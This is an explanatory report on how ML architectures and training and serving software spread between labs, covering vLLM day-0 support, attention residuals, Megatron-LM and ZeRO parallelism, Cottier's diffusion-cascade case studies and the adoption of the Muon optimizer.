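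This was routine by the autumn. Between 15 October and 12 November, vLLM announced day-0 support for nine models, from Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and others. Five of the nine posts list the model's developer as an author, and Nvidia's team wrote one alone. Most of the others credit Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's creators. Its engineers therefore work on designs from several competing labs, sometimes before release. They probably learn earlier than almost anyone which designs run well, though there is no sign that they pass on secrets.

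The same announcements also show that DSpark, a form of speculative decoding, has spread to four of the nine models, from Thinking Machines, Mistral, MiniMax and Meta. In speculative decoding, a small, fast "drafter" guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than producing them one at a time. vLLM contains the code for this, but a drafter has to suit its large model, so not every user gets the speedup automatically.

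Developers often keep improving a library's support for a new model after release day. vLLM's developers say they raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fivefold on a test of agent tasks within three weeks of the model's release. The release notes for vLLM 0.26.0 list six pieces of work on Inkling, from the basic model to support for compressed weights.

Support can also depend on the user's hardware. Rogge (2026), in *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, found that a week after Inkling 2 Mini's release, vLLM and SGLang could run it only in nightly builds, the unfinished versions that developers publish daily. The published instructions covered Nvidia's large data-centre chips but not the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Rogge gave the problem to an AI coding agent, which ran experiments for an afternoon and raised the speed for a single user from 136 to 190.6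 tokens per second.

### Where Inkling 2 Small got its attention residuals

Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026. The model has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The company planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The vLLM post on supporting the model from the day of release, by Inferact and Thinking Machines, came out on 12 November. The first feature in its summary is attention residuals.

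To see what these are, start with ordinary residual connections. A transformer layer does not replace the numbers it receives but adds its own output to them. If $v_0$ is the list of numbers that represents a token at the start, and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the outputs of successive sublayers (attention and feed-forward blocks), then sublayer $l$ receives

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} v_i$$

Every earlier output counts equally. In a deep model the sum keeps growing, and each layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of it. Attention residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

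$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

The weights $\alpha$ come from a small attention calculation. Each sublayer compares a learned query with a rescaled copy of every earlier output, then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals* that this calculation mixes the outputs of different layers for the same word, whereas ordinary attention mixes information from different words. The queries start at zero, so all earlier outputs have equal weight at the beginning of training.

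The full version must keep every sublayer's output. In a model with 93 layers, that means 186 outputs for each token, plus the starting numbers. A lighter version groups the sublayers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and applies the learned weights only between blocks. Compared with ordinary residuals, it adds about 4% overhead in training and about 2% when running the model.

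Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published the technique on 16 March 2026. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved models of several sizes. In the largest test, Moonshot trained a model with 48 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens and, according to Raschka, a second one with ordinary residuals for comparison. The new version matched or beat the ordinary one on every benchmark reported. DenseFormer, a 2024 design by Pagliardini and colleagues, already used learned weights on earlier layers, but they were the same for every token, whereas Moonshot's change with the text.

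Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a design from October 2025, with ordinary residuals, and the version with attention residuals was a later experiment. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* wrongly describes the technique as already part of Kimi Linear. His page on attention residuals corrects this and links to the released code, which settled the question.

Moonshot then used the technique in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which it released on 27 July. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small a little over three months later, less than eight months after the paper. Given how long pretraining takes, Thinking Machines must have chosen the design well before November. If it decided before the end of July, Moonshot's paper and the code published with it were probably enough for it to adopt the technique. If it decided later, K3 may have helped by showing that the technique works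 in a very large model. Neither company has published anything that settles this, and contact between researchers may also have played a part.

vLLM's developers had been running and speeding up K3 since October at the latest, so they already had code for attention residuals. That probably made Inkling 2 Small easier to support than K3. Thinking Machines can't have learned of the technique from the day-0 code for Inkling 2 Small, since the model already contained it.

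A serving engine also leaves out what a lab needs to train with the technique, so a lab that had only vLLM's code would have to work this out again. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model with the block version, describes one such problem. Training software has to save intermediate results to compute gradients later, and a straightforward version of full attention residuals saves three times as many per layer as usual. The AliceAI developers got back to the normal amount by recomputing the attention outputs when they were needed. They also kept a learned scaling step in the comparison between layers because it gave better results in their experiments.

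### How much do the designs borrow?

Türkoğlu measured how much code the language models in Transformers share. He counted how many of 164 designs with a known date of addition take at least two of the three core blocks (attention, feed-forward and decoder layer) from another model in the library.

| Year added | Designs | At least two core blocks from another model |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 3 (33%) |
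| 2021 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| 2022 | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Llama lends the most by far. It supplies 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks, to 47 designs, and DeepSeek-V3 comes second with 13.

Some of the sharp rise comes from a change in the library's coding style. Hugging Face's modular files, in which developers write a new model as an edit of an old one, came into use around 2024, when the share jumped. Türkoğlu says he cannot separate this effect from a real convergence of designs with his data.

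Even if the style had never changed, borrowed blocks would be weak evidence of how a design reached a lab. A lab normally finishes its design before anyone writes the class for Transformers. If the design resembles Llama's, the class can reuse Llama's blocks, whether the lab's researchers got the design from the library, Meta's paper or the earlier papers that Meta had combined. Llama's lead may also be partly due to timing. It was an early and very well-known open model, so when later models resemble both Llama and each other, Llama's code is the obvious choice to edit.

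The figures are better evidence that a conventional design is easy to release. A lab can get support in many tools with very little work if its model differs from Llama by a few lines of code, but not if it rebuilds all three blocks. Hugging Face is also developing a tool that finds the existing design most similar to a new model and drafts the conversion, which should make conventional designs even easier to release.

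Developers can also reuse a component without knowing whether it helps. In the same study, Türkoğlu randomly sampled 40 reports on models in the library and looked for claims that part of the architecture or training was new. Twelve reports made no such claim, and the other 28 made 73. Only 19 of those claims (26%) came with a controlled test, meaning a comparison with and without the new part at the same model size and with the same data. Another 20 came with a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Moonshot's test of attention residuals was unusually good by this standard.

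Two AI models coded the claims, and a third settled their disagreements. No human has checked the results, although a script confirmed that every quotation the models relied on appears in the report. One report, on the model LongCat-Flash, accounts for nine of the 27 claims from 2025, all without a controlled test. Labs may also have run tests that they did not publish. Still, a developer who sees a component in a successful model's code usually can't tell from the lab's report how much the component contributed. Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not help, so there is a real risk that a popular library will spread useless components as easily as useful ones.

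### Designs that do not fit

A library saves the most work for designs that resemble those it already contains, which can put better but unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the basic methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but they did not become widely used until GPUs, originally developed for video games, made them fast. A more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design whose unusual operations ran poorly on chips and software made for large matrix multiplications.

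vLLM had a similar built-in preference. PagedAttention assumes that the cache grows by one entry for each token. In a state-space model, a layer instead keeps a summary $h$ of fixed size and updates it with every token $x_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

State-space models are attractive because their summary takes up the same memory after ten tokens as after a million. But the summary has no growing list of entries for vLLM to divide into blocks, and some of vLLM's other features didn't work with it either. For example, vLLM can save the cache for a long introduction that many requests share. With an ordinary cache, it can keep any number of complete blocks, but a state-space summary is useful only if vLLM saved a copy exactly where the shared introduction ends.

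Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, the best-known state-space model, in December 2023. Transformers included it by March 2024, but vLLM did not until October. Jamba, AI21's hybrid of Mamba layers and attention, came out in March 2024, and vLLM could run it in July. Even then, vLLM kept the Mamba layers' summaries of earlier text separate from its paged memory. vLLM's developers rewrote the engine in early 2025, and the new version did not run state-space models at first. In November 2025, nearly two years after the Mamba paper, an article on the PyTorch blog described hybrids as "first-class citizens" in vLLM.

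Low demand also contributed to the delay. The original Mamba models were small, and few companies wanted to serve them to large numbers of users. Demand mattered for multi-head latent attention too, which vLLM's developers could evidently implement quickly once enough people cared about it. DeepSeek introduced the technique with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. vLLM could run the model from July, but it stored full-size keys and values, so users did not get the compressed cache, the design's main benefit. SGLang had a fast version by September. vLLM added its own at the start of February 2025, less than two weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1 made DeepSeek famous, and its developers reported room for about ten times as many tokens as before.

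A lab can shorten the wait for library support by writing the code itself. Moonshot's Kimi Linear is also a hybrid, and most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary much as Mamba does. In October 2025, Moonshot released the paper *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) together with specialised GPU code for these layers and a vLLM implementation. A year later, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 used Kimi Delta Attention, and so did another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Moonshot's code may have made that adoption easier, but nobody has shown how much.

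After vLLM's developers rebuilt the engine for hybrid models, it could support later hybrids without delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention, ran on vLLM on the day of its release in November 2026. Most of the engineering work therefore goes into supporting the first model with an unusual design, and later models with similar designs benefit from that work.

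New kinds of model still run into old assumptions. Most language models write one token after another, and serving engines rely on this. Some newer ones fill in a whole passage and refine it over several rounds. LLaDA, a research model of this kind with 8 billion weights, appeared in February 2025, but vLLM did not natively support such a model until June 2026, with DiffusionGemma. (The name refers to this way of writing text, not to the spread of techniques.)

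AI coding agents may weaken this kind of lock-in by making engines easier to adapt. In an afternoon, Rogge's agent got 40% more speed out of a card that the official instructions had left out. In October 2026, vLLM's developers and the company Reflection used agents to make Reflection's Beam model produce each token 2.71 times as fast. In both cases, however, the model already ran, and the agents only made it faster. Agents also can't make the chips themselves better suited to a new design.

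All of this evidence comes from models whose code and weights are public, and outsiders mostly cannot see what happens inside closed labs. Transformers and vLLM have permissive licences, which let a company modify the code and use it privately without telling anyone. Employees of Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have written for vLLM's blog, so people at these companies clearly work with the engine, but we cannot tell from this which of their own models run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the code that serves their flagship models. If either company had found attention residuals in Kimi K3's code in July and used them in its next model, outsiders would probably not know.

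## How did Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed spread large-scale training?

Transformers and vLLM are mostly for running finished models. Training takes several times as much memory, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. This was becoming a serious problem in 2019, when a good data-centre GPU had 32 GB of memory. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, which occupy only 3 GB at two bytes each. Training it took at least 24 GB for the weights and the numbers that go with them, plus about 60 GB for the intermediate results of a batch of 32 texts. GPT-3, published in 2020, had more than 100 times as many weights.

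Developers therefore spread a large model over many GPUs. The principle can be explained in a paragraph, and papers about large models often include little more than that. Writing the software is hard, because it must give each of hundreds of GPUs the right piece of the calculation without leaving them idle while they wait for each other. OpenAI did not release or explain the software it used for GPT-3, but two open-source libraries, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, gave other developers something comparable.

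### How Megatron-LM splits a layer

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU keeps a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the texts. After each step, the GPUs average their gradients. This speeds up training but saves no memory. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) instead divided the matrices inside each layer among GPUs, a technique now known as tensor parallelism.

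Take a feed-forward block and two GPUs. The block receives a table of numbers $X$ with one row per token. It multiplies $X$ by a matrix of weights $A$, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$:

$$Y=\mathrm{GeLU}(XA),\qquad Z=YB$$

If each GPU held half of the rows of $A$, it would have only part of the sum behind every number. The GPUs would then have to stop in the middle of the block and exchange results, because the parts must be added before GeLU is applied. GeLU roughly keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into something close to zero, so applying it to each part first can give the wrong answer. Suppose the two parts are 3 and −2, and simplify GeLU so that it turns every negative number into exactly zero. Adding first gives the correct answer, 1, while applying GeLU first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

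Shoeybi and colleagues split $A$ by columns:

$$Y_1=\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1),\qquad Y_2=\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2)$$

Each GPU now has complete numbers for half of the columns of $Y$, so it can apply GeLU on its own. To continue, it needs only the rows of $B$ that these columns multiply. They therefore split $B$ by rows:

$$Z=Y_1B_1+Y_2B_2$$

Each GPU computes one of the two terms. The GPUs then add the terms using an operation called an all-reduce, which leaves the full $Z$ on both. This is the only exchange in the block's forward pass. The backward pass, which computes gradients, needs one more at the block's entrance, because each GPU has only the part of the gradient for $X$ that comes from its own half of $A$.

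Attention is easy to divide because each GPU can take some of the heads. Like the feed-forward block, it needs one exchange between GPUs in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so a whole transformer layer needs four per training step.

Google's Mesh TensorFlow could already split matrices in similar ways in 2018, and Shoeybi and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on similar insights. But Mesh TensorFlow required developers to rewrite their models and relied on special software to translate them for the chips. Megatron-LM needed only a few extra operations in an ordinary PyTorch transformer, and Nvidia released the code with the paper. Shoeybi and colleagues used it to train a model of 8.3 billion weights on 512 GPUs, splitting each copy of the model across eight. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed they had measured when training a smaller model on a single GPU.

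Four exchanges per layer are practical only if the GPUs have very fast connections, as they do inside one server. When Microsoft researchers used Megatron-LM to split a model of 40 billion weights across two servers, each GPU reached less than 5% of its theoretical maximum speed.

Pipeline parallelism needs less communication because each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes on its results only once, after the last layer in the group. If the batch went through four GPUs in one piece, three of them would be idle at any time. The software therefore cuts the batch into smaller pieces and starts each piece before the previous one has gone through every GPU. With 12 pieces, the last one comes out after 15 steps, and each GPU has been busy for 12 of them, or 80% of the time. Google's GPipe worked this way in 2018. In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues published a guide to combining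 pipeline, tensor and data parallelism on thousands of GPUs, along with code in Megatron-LM.

### The memory arithmetic of ZeRO

DeepSpeed's best-known technique saves memory in a different way. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, started by counting what each GPU stores in data parallelism. With the Adam optimizer and the usual mixture of number formats, every weight needs 16 bytes:

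- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, which the optimizer needs because its changes are often tiny
- 4 bytes for each of Adam's two running averages, $m$ and $v$

At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 7.5 billion weights takes up 120 GB on every GPU, and 64 GPUs hold 64 identical copies. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) removes the duplicates in three stages. In the first, each GPU keeps the optimizer's 12 bytes per weight for only 1/64 of the weights. It updates those weights and sends the new values to the other GPUs. In the second stage, the GPUs also divide the gradients. In the third, they divide the weights too, and each GPU fetches a layer's weights just before it needs them and discards them afterwards.

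If $P$ is the number of weights in billions and $N$ the number of GPUs, the memory per GPU in gigabytes is:

| What the GPUs divide | Formula | $P=7.5$, $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16P$ | 120 GB |
| Optimizer data | $4P+12P/N$ | 30 + 1.4 = 31.4 GB |
| Optimizer data and gradients | $2P+14P/N$ | 15 + 1.6 = 16.6 GB |
| Everything | $16P/N$ | 1.9 GB |

The intermediate results come on top of this.

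ZeRO's first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, in which each GPU sends and receives about $2P$ numbers per step, half to add up the gradients and half to distribute the totals. These stages use the second half to distribute updated weights instead. The third stage needs $3P$, or 50% more, because each GPU fetches the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

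By this arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights would fit on 1,024 GPUs, using 15.6 GB on each. Rajbhandari and colleagues warned that training it on the hardware of the time could still take more than a year. When they wrote the paper, they had built only the first two of the three stages it described, so DeepSpeed users could not yet run the third.

ZeRO was also easier to adopt than Megatron-LM. To split a model's layers with Megatron-LM, a developer had to build the model from the library's own parts, and the library supported only a few designs. ZeRO required few changes to the model's code. On GPUs with 32 GB of memory, ordinary data parallelism could handle models of up to 1.4 billion weights, and ZeRO raised that limit to 13 billion. For still larger models, Rajbhandari and colleagues combined the two, using Megatron-LM to split layers within a server and ZeRO to save memory across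 servers.

### Who reused the code

Ben Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the Rethink Priorities case studies in 2022. He read papers and other public material on the nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a model to predict text, use all its weights for every token, and take at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them informative.

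Cottier also traced the software that developers had used to train large models:

| Model | Developer | Training software |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | JAX, Haiku |
| PaLM | Google | JAX, T5X |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | MindSpore |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
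| OPT-175B | Meta | Megatron-LM |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |

Megatron-Turing NLG hardly counts as diffusion, since its developers also made the two libraries. In the other four cases, a start-up, a volunteer collective, a research collaboration and Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, all built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. As far as Cottier could tell, Meta did not use DeepSpeed for OPT-175B. It used fully sharded data parallelism, its own implementation of the idea behind ZeRO's third stage.

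DeepMind and Google, the companies that least needed outside help, used their own software. Cottier concludes that open code made little difference to them and mattered more to Meta and EleutherAI. He estimates that the lack of existing open code still delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (with a 90% interval of one to six months) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six weeks). EleutherAI also copied hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved about a month.

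DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, and announced it a year later. Meta published OPT-175B, a roughly equivalent and partly open model, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the model was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. In mid-November 2022, Cottier still knew of no model that was clearly better than GPT-3 and that anyone could download.

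The 23 months run until Meta's paper came out, while the 7 months run only until training finished. Meta finished training about four months before publication, so the comparable figure is around 19 months. Meta took only an estimated 78 days to go from starting the project to having a trained model, so most of the lag passed before it had begun.

### Why most developers could not follow

All the papers in Cottier's case studies gave the model's design, its hyperparameters and details of the training process, so most developers did not lack ideas. He ranks computing power as the largest obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering.

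Cottier estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with free GPUs from a cloud company, but never got enough of them and ended up with a model about a ninth of the size. Computing also became much cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 but $1.7 million for OPT-175B, largely because Meta had newer chips.

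Salaries are a poor measure of how scarce expertise was because they leave out the cost of finding the few people who had trained a large model before. A university might not be able to hire those people at any salary it could pay. One researcher told Cottier that the main bottleneck for academics was hiring engineers to build the code, work that takes different skills from those a doctoral student learns. Every successful team had at least ten people, with the possible exception of BLOOM's.

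Cottier acknowledges that many of his estimates could be off by a factor of ten and that he relied heavily on intuition. He also studied models that developers had announced, so his data would probably leave out teams that gave up early for lack of usable code, and could therefore understate the software's importance. But a team that used Megatron-LM might have managed almost as quickly without it. Huawei, a large company, used other software to get PanGu-alpha running with 200 billion weights, although it trained the model on too little text to match GPT-3.

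Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and took a lot of time to use and extend. But he also called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have both. A student who had replicated GPT-2 was more enthusiastic, claiming that a high school student could do the same with the Megatron code and enough money. The two accounts are compatible, since GPT-NeoX-20B has 13 times as many weights as GPT-2 and Black had to adapt the code as well as run it.

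### Diffusion cascades

Cottier calls the wider process a diffusion cascade. A developer keeps a model secret, but others publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each makes it easier for the next team to build something similar. On a scale from one to five, he rates the importance of open-source tools at five, accumulated details from papers at four, and smaller models and datasets at three each.

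After OpenAI released GPT-2, Nvidia based its 8.3-billion-weight Megatron model closely on it. Microsoft's researchers combined Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed's ZeRO, and also used ZeRO to train Turing-NLG, which at 17 billion weights was the largest language model of its time. Nvidia then published ways of training much larger models, in effect replacing some of what OpenAI had kept to itself. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience built on the results. None of these teams needed OpenAI's own code, so OpenAI could not have stopped the spread by guarding it more closely.

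Publicity about GPT-3 made companies want a similar model, and the tools helped them once they had decided to build one. The top score for tools is therefore compatible with Cottier's view that the publicity sped up development more.

### Megatron Core and DeepSpeed in 2026

Nvidia's engineers still lead Megatron's development. In 2024 they moved its reusable parts into a library called Megatron Core, and Megatron-LM is now the example code built around it. Nvidia has done all development publicly since December 2025, according to the project's GitHub page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, so outsiders can now follow changes as they happen and propose their own.

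The main new difficulty is training mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs the memory of a huge model while giving each GPU relatively little to calculate. Developers usually place different experts (the parallel sub-networks) on different GPUs and send each token to the experts it needs. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that this traffic would take up nearly half of every training step on Nvidia's H100 chips with the standard code. They reduce it with DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek released as open source. HybridEP, a variant for Nvidia's newer systems, is in DeepSeek's code repository. A Chinese lab's technique has thus become part of Nvidia's training software, and anyone who trains with that software can use it.

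Yan and colleagues write that universities and companies have used this code to train models with up to trillions of weights on up to thousands of GPUs. Their main named example is Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 family. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the software because better training code makes its chips more attractive. Nvidia keeps adding other labs' designs to the software, including Falcon-H1, a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention that its developer blog covered in March 2026. A new design may therefore need separate code in Transformers, vLLM and Megatron Core before people can easily study, serve and train it.

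DeepSpeed no longer belongs to Microsoft alone. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) accepted it together with vLLM in May 2025 and now governs both projects. In May 2026, according to DeepSpeed's website, its developers published work on using the Muon optimizer and on running ZeRO's third stage faster on AMD's GPUs. But the models the website lists as its great successes, Megatron-Turing NLG and BLOOM, date from 2021 and 2022. Frontier labs may still use DeepSpeed without saying so, but there is little public evidence that they do.

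ZeRO has spread beyond DeepSpeed. Megatron Core has an optimizer that divides its state among the GPUs, as in ZeRO's first stage, and also supports fully sharded data parallelism. Counting only DeepSpeed's users would therefore seriously underestimate how widely the technique is used.

### How reinforcement-learning libraries use Megatron Core

Reinforcement learning needs two kinds of software at once, because the model has to write answers and then learn from them. Libraries such as verl, slime and Nvidia's NeMo RL coordinate the two. When they use Megatron Core for the training, a typical run goes like this:

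1. The library takes a pretrained model in Hugging Face's format, and a tool called Megatron-Bridge converts the weights to Megatron's.
2. An inference engine, such as vLLM, writes answers to a set of questions.
3. The library scores the answers.
4. Megatron Core computes the gradients and changes the weights.
5. Megatron-Bridge converts the new weights back for the inference engine, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

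Both engines often share the same GPUs, so each has to clear its data from memory before the other runs. The developers of a library like verl can leave splitting layers to Megatron Core and concentrate on this coordination. When Nvidia speeds up Megatron Core, the library's users can benefit by upgrading.

Combining a training engine with a separate inference engine also creates problems. The two do arithmetic slightly differently, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may even send the same token to different experts. The model is then in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model, which can make training unstable. One remedy, router replay, records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. Yan and colleagues credit an outside contributor with adding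 this to Megatron Core. This is upstreaming, in which a team adds its change to the shared version of a library so that all users receive it.

### Do the tools replace experts?

The libraries have reduced the number of people needed to write software for large-scale training. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. OpenAI had a core team of about 25 for GPT-3, and Meta had 11 for OPT-175B. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was copying a model it knew would work and had newer chips as well as better tools.

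They have not made expertise unnecessary, though. Yan and colleagues state in bold type that having many techniques "does not automatically translate into high performance". Their own settings for DeepSeek-V3 show why:

| | 1,024 H100 chips | 256 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that share each attention layer | 2 | 1 |
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 4 |
| GPUs that share the experts | 64 | 64 |
| Main difficulty | Traffic between servers | The ordinary processor can't issue instructions fast enough |
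| Trillion operations per second per GPU | 368 | 1,048 |

The model is the same, but the engineers had to solve a different problem on each system. They cannot test every combination of settings on a model of this size, and they say that even the best combinations they found may not be optimal. Each improvement also tends to expose another bottleneck. For example, storing numbers in a more compact format speeds up the GPUs until they have to wait for instructions.

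Small gains in efficiency save a lot of computing at this scale. EleutherAI got about 37.5% of the theoretical speed out of its GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, while Nvidia reports up to 47% in its own benchmarks on newer chips. Going from 37.5% to 47% on the same chips would cut the GPU time for a run by a fifth. In Cottier's rough model of the trade-off between money and expertise, someone with about $2 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 only with the staff and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded less efficient software and more failed attempts. Money can therefore replace some expertise, but the teams that most need to save on computing often can't hire experts.

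Some of this knowledge has since become public. Yan and colleagues describe how to find a good configuration by first making the model fit in memory, then dividing it with as little communication as possible, and finally measuring what slows training down. Nvidia also publishes tested settings for popular models, a memory calculator, and a way to try out a configuration on a single GPU before renting a whole cluster. These resources help most with well-known designs on Nvidia's chips. A team using a new design or another company's hardware has to work out much more for itself.

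AI agents may take over part of this tuning, because a change in speed is quick to measure. It is harder for both agents and people to practise handling mistakes that only show up weeks into a run on thousands of GPUs. Someone still has to decide whether to restart the run, and so far the libraries have reduced the need for people who write parallel code much more than the need for people who make that decision.

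## Can a technique spread without a paper, and can a paper fail to spread one?

Megatron-LM and ZeRO had both papers and public code, so it is hard to tell whether the papers or the code did more to spread the techniques. FlashAttention had a paper and code from the start. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, released the Muon optimizer as code and explained it in a blog post. DeepSeek described GRPO in a paper but did not release the code it had trained with. OpenAI published neither the method nor the code for o1, its first reasoning model, but competitors still had similar models within months.

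### How Muon works

Adam treats every weight separately, whereas Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running total of the gradients, called momentum:

$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the matrix of gradients at step $t$, and $\mu$, often 0.95, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Every matrix can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. In a momentum matrix, a few singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the layer a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon sets all the singular values to 1, which is called orthogonalization, and updates the weights with $UV^\top$. If two singular values are 10 and 0.1, plain momentum moves the layer 100 times as far in the first direction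 as in the second, while Muon moves it equally far in both. Jordan suspects this helps because the neglected directions matter for learning.

Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long. Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each iteration then changes every singular value $x$ to

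$$3.4445x-4.7750x^3+2.0315x^5$$

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The value never settles at 1, but Jordan found that anything from about 0.7 to 1.3 worked just as well, and chose coefficients that raise small values quickly. Muon is meant for the matrices inside the network. AdamW still handles the remaining weights, including those that turn words into numbers at the start and back into words at the end.

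### From a Twitter thread to trillion-weight models

Jordan defined the Muon optimizer in a Twitter thread on 4 October 2024. Eleven days later, it set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an improvement by a factor of 1.35. A detailed write-up followed in December, but Jordan, who has since joined OpenAI, never turned it into a formal paper. According to *Muon Optimizer Guide*, a post on Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su's blog, kexue.fm, Jordan thinks writing a paper has nothing to do with whether an optimizer works.

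The contest partly served as peer review. A training step takes longer with Muon than with AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn equally well from the same data could have set a new record by switching back. By the time of the write-up, seven researchers had set 12 more records, all with Muon.

Su wrote *Muon Optimizer Appreciation* on kexue.fm when Muon was attracting attention on Twitter. He took the optimizer's three coefficients from the official code, where he found only a vague comment about their origin, and ran a numerical search to work out how someone could have arrived at them. Moonshot began reproducing Muon around December 2024, according to toothacher17, a pseudonymous former employee.

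The official version was not good enough for Moonshot's purposes. As Su (2025) recounts in *Why Did We Choose to Try Muon?*, it learned quickly at first, but Adam soon caught up and the model's internal numbers showed signs of trouble. Adding weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that AdamW also uses, fixed this. Moonshot also changed the size of the updates. In an orthogonalized matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, a typical number is $1/\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, or about 0.016 for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. Adam's updates are typically 0.2 to 0.4 before the step size is applied. Moonshot therefore multiplies Muon's by

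$$0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$$

which is 12.8 in this example and brings the typical number to 0.2. A lab can then keep the step size and weight decay that it has already tuned for AdamW.

On 24 February 2025, less than five months after the thread, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. They had used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and they released their code. Other large models followed:

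| Model | Developer | Date | Change to Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | A limit on attention scores |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | Moonshot's update size |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | Separate orthogonalization for each attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | More precise orthogonalization |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Separate treatment of each attention head |

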